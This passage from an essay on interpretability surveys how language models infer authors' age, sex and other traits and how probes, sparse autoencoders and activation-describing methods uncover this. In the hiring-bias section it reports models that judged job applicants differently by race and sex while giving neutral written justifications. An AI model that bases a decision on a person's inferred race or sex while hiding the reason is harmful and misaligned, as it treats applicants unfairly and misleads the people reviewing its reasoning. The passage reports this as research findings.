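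These explanations describe part of the mechanism but don't give the pattern a meaning that a reader could use. Researchers can find the critical positions only by running several teachers and comparing their choices. A number in such a position is connected to owls only in relation to one set of weights. The pattern comes closer to being nameless than any in the studies of human authors.

Human writing probably does not reveal traits in the same way. People do not share starting weights with a language model, so the theorem does not apply to human text. Subliminal learning also involves training a model on thousands of examples from one teacher, which changes the model's preferences. A model that guesses a stranger's age has to get the evidence from the text in its prompt, and putting the teacher's numbers in a prompt had no effect.

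A model can learn to recognize a trait in strangers only if the trait affects many people's writing in a similar way. Researchers could measure that effect as a statistical difference between groups of texts if they knew what to count. To look for patterns in human writing that have no name, they could match texts on topic, mask the stated facts and give a simple classifier every feature people can name. If a language model still predicted the trait better, the extra accuracy might come from unnamed patterns, or from ordinary features and combinations that nobody had thought to list.

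## Finding information about the author inside the model

Researchers can't tell from a language model's answers which cues it used, and its explanations may be wrong. With an open model, they can also examine the activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Each layer produces a list of them for every token, with 5,120 entries in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Information about the writer is usually spread over many entries, so no single entry is likely to mean "the writer is about 40". The same entries also carry information about grammar, topic and whatever else the network needs for its predictions.

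### Training a probe

To build a probe that reads a writer's sex from the activations, a researcher collects texts by people who have reported their sex, runs each text through the model, and records the activations at a chosen layer and token. The probe multiplies each recorded number x by a weight w, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

p(female) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

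With just two activations, 2 and −1, and weights of 0.5 and −1, the score is 2 and the probability is 88 percent. Training adjusts the probe's weights to fit the labels but leaves the language model unchanged.

The researcher then has to test the probe on new authors, because a linear classifier with more weights than training examples can almost always reproduce its training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. For example, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained a probe for sex with 5,120 weights on only 1,920 conversations. All of an author's texts also need to be on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise the probe can score well by recognizing individual authors.

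### Probes for a chatbot's users

Chen and colleagues wanted to show people what a chatbot had inferred about them. They knew of no suitable collection of real conversations with labeled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write 13,900 conversations. In each one, the imaginary user had an assigned age group, sex, education level or economic status. They added the start of a reply to the end of each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained probes on the activations at its last token. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were 98 percent accurate for age, 94 percent for sex, 96 percent for education and 97 percent for economic status.

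Nineteen real people then used the chatbot to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. For two of the three tasks, they could see the probes' readings on a dashboard. After six turns of conversation, on average 78 percent of the readings for age, sex and education matched what participants had reported. Chen and colleagues didn't ask about economic status. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70 percent for men and 59 percent for women.

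The 78 percent is less impressive than it looks because the participants were so similar. All 19 had a college degree or more, and 17 were between 18 and 34. The probe for age put everyone from 18 to 64 in one group. A dashboard that always displayed "adult, college-educated, female" would have averaged at least 82 percent, because it would have been right about the education of all 19 participants, the age group of at least 17 and the sex of 11. *Language Models Model Us* raises a separate concern that people who see the readings may change how they write.

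### How much the wording gives away

The scores on synthetic conversations have a different weakness. A probe can succeed just because the words make the trait obvious, in which case almost any record of those words would contain the trait. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this by training classifiers on counts of short word sequences from the same conversations, without using Llama's activations. These classifiers were 92 to 98 percent accurate, and all four of the probes' best scores fell within the classifiers' margins of error.

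Chen and colleagues found that their probes became more accurate in deeper layers, and took this as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text. But accuracy would rise with depth even if the probes only picked up which words the user typed. In the first layer, the activations at the last token, "is", contain hardly anything except that token, and attention has to bring in information from the rest of the conversation.

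Garg proposes comparing every probe with two reference points. The floor is the score that simple features of the text can achieve, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the whole text. What matters is how much of the distance between them the probe covers:

share = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Some probes do very well on this measure. Garg reexamined a study in which probes learned to distinguish true from false statements about the sizes of numbers and were then tested on judging translations between Spanish and English. Word counts learned from the first task were useless for the second, with 49 percent accuracy, while the probes reached 97 percent. If the ceiling is 100 percent, the probes covered (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94 percent, of the distance between the word-count baseline and the ceiling.

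For the traits of imaginary users, the baseline was so high that the probes had almost no room to improve on it. Garg concludes that the probes' scores can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its user. This problem especially affects hidden traits, because weighted word counts already predict a blogger's sex quite well. To be evidence of more than word counts capture, a probe would have to beat a strong word-count program on the same human authors.

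Users' traits are much harder to infer from real conversations. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, trained probes on two open models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. They used two collections totaling more than 34,000 English conversations between chatbots and people who had described themselves. The probes beat simple baselines in some later layers, but their best F1 scores were around 0.4 with all groups included and around 0.7 with two groups of equal size, where random guessing would give 0.5. The probes did best at predicting the user's proficiency in English.

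These scores could be low even if the models missed little, because many conversations may have contained no evidence about the user. In the larger collection, the researchers supplied the opening prompt for three quarters of the conversations. If 40 percent of conversations revealed the user's sex and the rest contained no evidence of it, even a perfect reader would be right only 70 percent of the time. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) argues that in bias audits, too, a probe's score depends on how many inputs contain evidence and how many examples were available to the probe, as well as on the model.

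A probe can also detect a correlate of the trait instead of the trait itself. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that conversation topics acted to some extent as proxies for demographic groups. If women in the training data asked more often about travel, a probe trained to detect women could learn to detect travel questions instead. It would still be labeled "sex" and still score above chance on new users. A researcher could check for this by testing the probe on men and women who asked about the same thing.

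### Age in a model's recurrent state

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, looked for traits in a different part of the model, the recurrent state. A standard transformer stores separate numbers for each earlier token. Some newer models also compress the earlier text into a recurrent state, a fixed-size set of numbers that every new token updates. In Qwen3.5-2B, a small model of this kind, the state has about 4.7 million numbers. Fu and colleagues used a random sample of 8,192 of them, less than 0.2 percent, to predict the ages of 300 authors.

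The age predictions were off by 6.56 years on average, while always guessing the median age of the training authors was off by 11.30 years. The predictions were within five years of the correct age 48 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the median. Sex, relationship status and education were also predictable to some degree. All of an author's comments were in the same split of the data, so the classifier couldn't have succeeded by recognizing authors from the training data.

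However, the 300 authors are synthetic profiles, and a language model generated their comments, so real people's writing might reveal age less clearly. The baseline used no text, so the study doesn't show whether the recurrent state predicts age better than word counts would. It does show that a small part of what the model retains from a text is enough to estimate the fictional author's age, even though nobody trained the model to do so.

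### Information the model has but may not use

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may never use it. *It's How You Ask* (2026) found both used and unused information in one small Llama model. Probes identified whether the name at the end of a message was male or female with up to 72 percent accuracy, but changing the name had no effect on the model's output. Probes for linguistic features associated with men's or women's speech were more than 97 percent accurate, and these features did affect the output. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) distinguishes between demographic information being readable in a model and being used by it.

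To test for use, researchers change the activations and check whether the model's behavior changes. A trained probe's weights define a direction in the activations, for instance from "male" toward "female". Chen and colleagues added a multiple of such a direction while Llama 2 answered questions:

new activations = old activations + N × direction

For each trait, they chose 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, pushing the activations in opposite directions, and asked GPT-4 to match each answer to a type of user. Guessing would be right half the time. They tested the original probes and a second set, trained on the end of the user's last message instead of the added sentence.

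| Trait | Accuracy, original probes | Answers matched, original probes | Accuracy, second set | Answers matched, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| Sex | 94% | 80% | 91% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 87% | 93% | 100% |
| Economic status | 97% | 93% | 95% | 97% |

The second set was slightly worse at reading every trait but better at changing the answers, so the direction that best reveals a trait isn't necessarily the one that most affects behavior. Some effects were surprising. Llama 2 originally suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after a push toward low economic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

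Strongly altering a model's internal state can produce a stereotype that the model would not have applied by itself. A session with one male participant is better evidence that the model uses its guess about a user's gender without such intervention. The dashboard showed him as female while the chatbot was recommending dresses, so the reading was wrong about him but matched how the chatbot was treating him. Chen and colleagues report several such cases.

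Removing information about a trait from a model avoids the problem of pushing its activations artificially. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen job applicants. When given realistic details about the company, the models favored Black over White candidates and female over male candidates, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percent. The researchers calculated the average activations for each group on a separate set of invented scenarios and used the difference as the direction for race or sex. They then moved the models' activations for each applicant to the midpoint along that direction, which usually reduced the gap to less than 1 percent.

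Removing the direction for race also reduced the gap when the only sign of an applicant's race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Morehouse College, which has mostly Black students. A college also indicates region and prestige, but the direction came from scenarios unrelated to these colleges, so the models were probably inferring race and using it. In their written reasoning, the models gave neutral justifications for the same biased decisions.

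Fu and colleagues also tested whether the model uses information in its recurrent state, but they tested this with instructions rather than age. In pairs of conversations where an application had given the model different instructions, they replaced the recurrent state from one conversation with that from the other. In all 384 pairs, the model's next answer shifted toward the other conversation's instruction, and on average the odds rose about sixfold. The recurrent state therefore affects what the model does, but the experiment doesn't show whether the information about age has any effect.

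Researchers can also trace individual neurons, the units that make up each layer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does this for a model completing a Wikipedia-style profile of a user who has mentioned, for example, that they enjoy lifting heavy weights. The neurons it lists for the model's guess at the user's sex include one that responds to the word "gender" in the template, so a neuron can contribute to a guess about someone without containing any information about them.

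### Features that nobody has labeled

A probe finds only what its maker has labeled. If nobody thinks to ask whether a text was typed on a phone, nobody will train a probe for it. A sparse autoencoder needs no such labels. It is a second, much simpler network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once:

f = ReLU(A × h + a)

ĥ = B × f + b

Here h is the list of activations and f the longer list of features. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, and ĥ is an attempt to reconstruct h from the features. Training adjusts the tables A and B and the offsets a and b to minimize

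loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ × (sum of the features in f)

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction. The second penalizes active features, and λ sets how strongly. Other versions instead limit the number of active features. The one in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) has 82,944 features and allows 64 to be active at a time.

Because each feature is active on relatively few texts, it often corresponds to something more specific than a single neuron does. *Position* (2025) recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknowns and mentions that early ones trained on images learned features for edges without any labels. With a language model, a researcher can collect the passages where a feature is most active and try to work out what they share. If the passages were all written on phones, the researcher would have found a trait nobody was looking for.

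A sparse autoencoder can miss faint cues. Suppose the penalty weight λ is 0.4 and the activations have a component of size 1 in some feature's direction. Leaving the feature out adds 1² = 1 to the loss. Including it at a value of 0.8 adds only 0.36, made up of 0.2² for the remaining error and 0.4 × 0.8 for the penalty, so the autoencoder includes it. But a component of size 0.1 adds only 0.01 if it is left out and 0.04 if it is fully included. In this simple case, the autoencoder leaves out any component smaller than 0.2. A language model might get useful information about the author from many such small components.

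Even large features may not be the ones the model uses. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026) cites evidence that sparse autoencoders can fail to recover a language model's true features. The paper applies the method to records of what people do online rather than what they write.

### Gwern's proposal to measure truesight in bits

In 2025, Gwern, the essayist whose comment GPT-4's base model recognized, proposed a way to use such features to measure everything a model infers about an author. The proposal, *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, compares a text's list of features to DNA. Geneticists learned a lot from identical twins without knowing what any gene did, because they knew how similar the twins' genes were. Researchers can likewise compare the features of texts they know are by the same person without knowing what any feature means.

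The first step is to collect an author's texts on many topics and keep the features that stay the same, which Gwern calls a persona. Comparing texts that one person writes on different days in response to the same prompt would show how much the features vary by chance. This variation limits how much any one text can reveal about its author. The next step is to hold author X's persona fixed inside the model while it predicts a text by author Y. If inferences about the author help prediction, the model's log loss should rise, and the increase would measure how much they help. Gwern gives 0.01 bits per character as an example of a possible result.

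The next step in the proposal is to add facts about Y to the prompt, such as age, sex and location, and measure how much of the lost prediction accuracy they restore. If the wrong persona raised the prediction loss by 0.010 bits per character and these facts lowered it by 0.006, they would account for 60 percent of the increase. Gwern expects a few basic facts to explain most of the benefit and tens of thousands of subtler attributes to explain the rest. Any increase that no description of Y could remove might reflect the model's reliance on patterns that language can't describe, although a description might also fail because the fixed features override it.

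Measuring how much a wrong author hurts prediction would overstate how much knowing the right one helps. In the earlier spelling example, knowing the writer's nationality saves 0.53 bits. A predictor that is certain of the wrong nationality has an expected loss of 3.0 bits, which is 2.5 bits more than one that knows the right nationality. That increase is nearly five times the 0.53-bit saving. Replacing Y's persona with an average over many authors would give a fairer estimate.

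Holding features fixed could also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the author, as biasing GPT-2's attention probably did. Fixing Y's own persona while the model predicts Y's text would be a useful control, since any increase in loss would then come from the intervention. The features that stay constant across someone's texts may describe the forum, the period or the format instead of the person.

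Gwern also suggests questioning the persona. With the features fixed, the model would answer "Where are you from?" as the author might, which would reveal its best guess about the author's origin. The model would probably name a city even if it had no evidence, so researchers would need to check the answers against facts about real authors. They could then see how accuracy improves with more text, and which sentences reveal the most about the author.

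All this is still a proposal, and no published study appears to have made the measurement in bits. *From Genes to Tokens* (Pronin and Kazartsev, 2026) independently bases a method for stylometry on the genome-wide association study, which tests a huge number of genetic variants one at a time for a link with a trait. But it analyzes the text itself, not the features inside a language model.

### Features as a record of style

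Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders on writing style, mostly to control or classify text. *Steered Generation via Gradient Descent on Sparse Features* (2025) represents subtle styles as sets of features and adjusts those features to turn one style into another. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses features to classify a text as written by a person or a machine, and aims to let people inspect the evidence for each verdict. The book-writing study looks for features linked to recurring habits in generated prose, then changes candidate features to check whether they affect the writing.

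The method closest to Gwern's persona is GLASS. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed it in *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* to make Llama 3 write like a particular user. GLASS averages the features over every token of the user's earlier texts, converts the average back into activations, and adds these to the model's own activations while the model writes. It also makes a second adjustment for the type of request, since people write differently in emails than in forum posts.

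The researchers tested GLASS on 200 users per task and compared its output with what each user had written. On one task, GLASS scored 0.187 for shared words, compared with 0.155 for the unadjusted model and 0.178 for the best competing method. Removing the averaged features lowered the score to 0.162, while removing the second adjustment lowered it only to 0.177. On another task, GLASS came fourth by the same measure.

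Shared words can reflect a user's favorite subjects as easily as their style. To separate the two, the researchers varied the topics and lengths of the texts used to build the profile. Profiles built from sparse features held up better than those built directly from activations, which suggests they contain less of the subject matter. But GLASS tests imitation, and the researchers did not check whether the averaged features reveal a user's age or sex, or how many bits the features save when the model predicts the user's next text.

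## Whether what is found inside a model can be put into words

Someone who finds a feature that predicts an author's age still has to work out what the feature responds to. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a forum post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, reports that Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, expected this to become easier as models improved, and later harder again. Hubinger cautions that the post is his own interpretation of Olah's views.

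### The predicted rise and fall

On this account, the simplest models are easy to understand, since anyone can read the coefficients of a linear regression. Somewhat larger models are confusing because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer. Olah found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, a weaker one. He expected this trend to continue until models performed at about human level, after which their concepts would stay sharply defined but become "quite alien". Hubinger suspects that models would then become harder to interpret only because of the limits of human inspectors, and that inspectors with enough AI assistance might keep up.

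Hubinger expects interpretability to remain useful all the way to artificial general intelligence, so "human level" here must mean general ability rather than the score on one task. Judged only by token guessing, language models would already seem to be past the peak, since GPT-Neo-125M scored higher than every player in the games of Shlegeris and colleagues, even though it was far worse than people at writing.

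The predicted decline also depends on models acquiring concepts unlike ours, not just predicting better than people do. Their lead over human readers is a reason to look for such concepts, but it doesn't prove they exist, because the lead may come largely from stronger memory.

### New words for a model's concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, so people will have to coin words for the machines' concepts. One of their examples is move 37 of the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts, and if a general idea lay behind it, nobody has yet worked out what it was. The three researchers expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people, which agrees with the falling part of Olah's curve.

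They argue for less than their title suggests. In reply to the objection that existing words are enough, they accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, though perhaps in a long and cumbersome way. They want new words because people need short names to think with. Someone who had to describe a house every time instead of naming it would have trouble talking about houseboats. The dispute is therefore about the length of descriptions. Length also separates a habit that a reader can check from a table of a thousand weights.

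Some evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that went beyond human knowledge and taught them to four grandmasters who had each won a world championship title. But they looked specifically for concepts they could teach, so the result doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. A grandmaster might also learn to play by a concept without being able to state it.

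Nobody appears to have tried this with author traits, although the experiment would be simple. Researchers could pick pairs of blog posts that differ strongly in one feature, tell readers which post in each pair a man wrote, and then test them on new pairs. If they then scored above the 60 percent that untrained readers scored, it would show that people can learn the cue, whether or not they could describe it.

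A coined word can also help a model describe its own concepts. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) added words to Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The researchers created one new embedding and kept the rest of the model fixed. They took 700 questions, added a request to each, such as "Give me a ___ answer" with the new word in the blank, and paired each question with three answers that shared some property, such as being one sentence long. Training adjusted the new embedding until the word made such answers more likely than the model's usual ones.

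The researchers then asked the model what the word meant, although it had never seen a definition. For a word that stood for wrong answers, Gemma wrote that such answers lacked coherence and were "like a digital shrug". To check a description, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured how far the answers moved:

share of gap closed = (score with description − usual score) / (score of training answers − usual score)

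For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for one word averaged 1.2. When asked for synonyms of this word, Gemma gave "lack" as one of them. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average to 15.8 sentences, which closes 65 percent of the gap between the usual answers and the training answers.

Across seven concepts, the trained words closed 92 percent of the gap on average. Longer descriptions, which a larger model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83 percent, and the first synonym Gemma gave closed 25 percent.

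The longer descriptions did worst on the concept most like a habit of style. One word stood for answers in which "like" made up about 9 percent of all words, compared with the usual 0.3 percent. The word standing for this habit reproduced it fully, but the description closed only 32 percent of the gap and the best synonym 5 percent. Any English speaker could describe this habit in a few words, so a model's failure to describe a cue doesn't show that the cue can't be put into words.

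The opposite problem is that a description can pass Hewitt and colleagues' check, which tests whether it has the right effect on a model, without helping a person at all. The word "lack" also shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4, but no person would guess that a "lack answer" is a short one. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

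None of these concepts is an author trait. A researcher could train a new word on the writing of people in their forties, ask the model what it means, and test whether human readers can use the description to recognize other writers of that age. Hewitt and colleagues propose similarly turning the hidden signals in subliminal learning, in which lists of numbers passed on a preference for owls, into new words to study them.

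### Explanatory optimism

Interpretability researchers usually assume that people can understand what a model has learned. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) presents this assumption as a conjecture called explanatory optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to an intelligent system's behavior. The weak form is that they can understand most of the important behavior. Both forms apply only to systems whose knowledge falls within some "explanatory complexity class", a limit on how complex the explanations may be. The paper leaves the definition of this class to later work.

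The conjecture draws on the physicist David Deutsch, who compared understanding with computation. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can run, if it has enough time and memory. Perhaps a person can likewise follow any explanation that another mind could. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), adds a reason to expect that networks contain explanations. As a network learns to generalize, it develops internal structures that compress information about the world. Good scientific explanations also compress observations by exploiting regularities, so these structures may amount to implicit explanations.

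Neither point is a proof, and the first paper also leaves the proof of universality to future work. But it argues that interpretability depends on the weak form, because researchers can't explain networks that people can't understand. A convincing argument against the weak form should therefore make researchers reconsider their work. This dependence gives the field a strong reason to find out whether the conjecture is true, but it isn't evidence for the conjecture.

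Whether the conjecture holds for inferences about authors depends largely on what counts as "important". Suppose a thousand faint cues together raise a model's accuracy from 60 to 80 percent, but removing any one of them makes no measurable difference. If we judge each cue separately, none is important, and the conjecture could be true even if nobody ever described this ability. If we judge them together, they are important, and we have to decide whether someone with the full table of cues and weights understands the inference. Deutsch's analogy suggests that they do, since a person with enough time could work through the table. The link between explanation and compression is a reason to doubt it, because a table that long compresses very little.

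### Labels for features and what they leave out

The features of a sparse autoencoder come without names, so a person or a language model usually labels each one after reading the passages where it is most active. Researchers then score the label by how well it predicts the feature's activity in other text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes labeling as the slowest stage and the one where the method becomes less reliable.

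Suppose a feature labeled "British spelling" is active in 100 passages of a test set. Someone who has only the label expects the feature to be active in 50 passages and is right about 40 of them. The label is usually right when it applies, but it misses 60 of the 100 passages. The feature might respond to British writers more generally, including those who used no word with a distinctive spelling. It might also respond to a mixture that no phrase covers. A low score for a label can therefore mean either that the label is poor or that no phrase describes the feature.

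Labels based on the passages where a feature is most active can also miss weaker activity that carries evidence about the author. A feature might be very active on "whilst" and slightly active on a hundred other words that British writers prefer. Its label would mention "whilst", though most of the evidence about the author could come from the other words. No published study appears to have scored labels for features that predict an author's age or sex.

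Sparse autoencoders also fail to reproduce part of the activations, partly because they leave out small components. Researchers measure how much of the activations a reconstruction captures as the share of variance explained:

share explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 10 from their mean and their reconstruction has an average squared error of 2, the reconstruction explains 80 percent of the variance. But variance explained is a poor guide to how much information the reconstruction keeps. All the evidence about an author's age might lie in directions that account for 1 percent of the variance, so a reconstruction that explains 80 percent could lose all of it. The missing 20 percent could also contain nothing about the author. A researcher could test this by subtracting the reconstruction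 from the activations and training a probe to predict age from what is left. If that probe predicted age better than one trained on the reconstruction, the features would be missing much of the model's information about age.

### Translating activations into text

Newer methods describe the activations directly, without first listing features. One approach trains a model to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) extends this to questions of any kind, and cites an earlier decoder by Choi and colleagues that describes how a model represents its user. Training requires questions with known answers, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports problems with both the standard set of training conversations and one of the training tasks.

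Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers. Their method starts with two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activations at one token and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this description and tries to reproduce the activations. The verbalizer earns a reward for helping it succeed:

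reward = −|h − ĥ|²

Here h is the original list of activations and ĥ is the reconstruction. Both copies first train on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, because an untrained verbalizer produces nonsense. The reward doesn't require readable English, but this initial training and an additional penalty keep the descriptions readable. By the end of training, the reconstructions explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance.

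The descriptions can be wrong about details. For example, they might mention a king who doesn't appear in a text about a historical dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the descriptions more reliable about general themes and about claims that recur at several neighboring tokens.

The researchers report that the descriptions reveal traits of a user, such as gender or occupation, when a model can infer them from the context. In one case, an inferred trait explained why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, including Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. It still answered one prompt in Russian after the researchers changed a mention of vodka to champagne. They then found faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with answers in the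 original language. On such data, guessing the writer's first language from faint traces in the English would help a model predict the answer.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the method on author traits. They used posts from the Blog Authorship Corpus by bloggers in three age groups, English essays by people with nine different native languages, and book excerpts from three periods between 1700 and 1920. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to infer the age group, native language or period, either from the text or from descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random points in the text. The researchers tried 32 ways of asking, and Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of them.

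Qwen's activations contained information about authors that Qwen didn't use well when asked directly, and some of this information could be put into English. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, inferred the authors' traits far better from the text alone than Qwen did from the descriptions. So the descriptions didn't reveal anything about these traits that could only be learned from Qwen's activations. The test also used Qwen, not people, to read the descriptions.

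Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer more to work from, adding activations from more layers and earlier tokens, and rewarded it for true statements. This improved results on most of their tests but hardly changed the result for bloggers' ages. They suggest that Qwen's activations may contain little information about age, since age was also harder for Opus to infer than the other two attributes. Accuracy on a book's period rose early in training and then fell, even though the reconstructions kept improving. The verbalizer may have replaced information about the period with details that were more useful for reconstructing the activations.

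A description can identify the right activations without explaining what they contain. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right activations from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Yet simple probes classified the same activations better than the trained describer did, which suggests that the descriptions left out some information the probes could use. Comparing how well a probe and a reader of the descriptions each predict an author's age would measure how much of the model's information about age is missing from the descriptions.

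Even if the reader scored perfectly, we still wouldn't know which cues led the model to its conclusion. Researchers could look for those cues by describing the difference between the average activations for two groups of authors. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied differences of this type, though not between authors. When they added and subtracted activations to form analogies, the descriptions usually named the target word but rarely the subtracted word. A description of "women minus men" might therefore mention what is typical of women's posts but omit what is typical of men's.

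### What a model is ready to say

A model may use a property of a text without having its name available. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this in Anthropic's Claude models. They wanted to find the part of the activations that a model could put into words if the occasion arose. For each layer, they measured how small changes in the activations affect the final layer, now and at later tokens, and averaged the effects over a thousand texts. Leaving out a normalization step, the result is

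word scores = U × J × h

where h is the list of activations, J the table of average effects, and U the table with which the model turns its final activations into scores for tokens. The highest-scoring words are the ones that these activations make the model most disposed to say.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the same passage twice, each time after a different question. When it had to predict the next word, it correctly supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared among the top words. When it had to name the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three places in the passage. The researchers found the same pattern with other properties, such as tense.

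Researchers replaced the internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model worked on Spanish passages. The model answered "French" when asked which language it was reading, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model apparently used one representation of the language to answer questions and another to predict text.

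Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with a writer's age or sex. If those traits work the same way, a model could adjust its predictions to a writer's age and still answer badly when asked how old the writer is, because the question tests a different process from the one that helps the model predict the writer's next word.

The part of a model's activations that it can put into words accounts for at most 10 percent of their variance but has a disproportionate effect on the model's output. When the researchers divided the representations of individual concepts into this part and the rest, this part contained only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. Replacing it with the same part of another concept's representation moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers 59 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent when they replaced the rest.

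Most ordinary prediction seems to depend little on the content that can be put into words. The researchers removed the ten most active directions that represent words at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. At most positions in ordinary text, this disrupted the model's predictions far less than it disrupted its answers to questions that require an unstated intermediate step. But their summary measure for ordinary text counts only changes in the model's best guess, so it would miss most effects of faint cues about an author.

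The experiments don't show that 90 percent of what a model represents is beyond human language, because they tested which words the model was ready to produce, not what a person could say about its representations. The word "adjective" was missing while the model predicted one, but grammarians have used the term for centuries. When Gurnee and colleagues compared this part of the activations with the features of a sparse autoencoder, most features lay outside it. Those features mainly concerned syntax and bookkeeping, which people can describe, though doing so may be tedious.

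The experiments also offer a small test of Olah's curve. In questions with an unstated intermediate step, the researchers swapped the model's internal word for that step, such as "spider" for "ant" in a question about the number of legs. The answer changed accordingly in 54 percent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent with the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Nameable concepts were therefore at least as easy to find and change in the larger models. But the test started from concepts people can name, so it couldn't detect any others.

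The method has a similar limitation because it can only report single tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept without a short name may be spread across many words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) proposes a way to read out concepts that take several tokens, but the approach still requires candidate phrases to compare with the activations.

At some positions, Gurnee and colleagues could not make sense of the top words. They don't know whether these words are noise from the averaging, reflect concepts that no single token can name, or have a meaning they failed to recognize.
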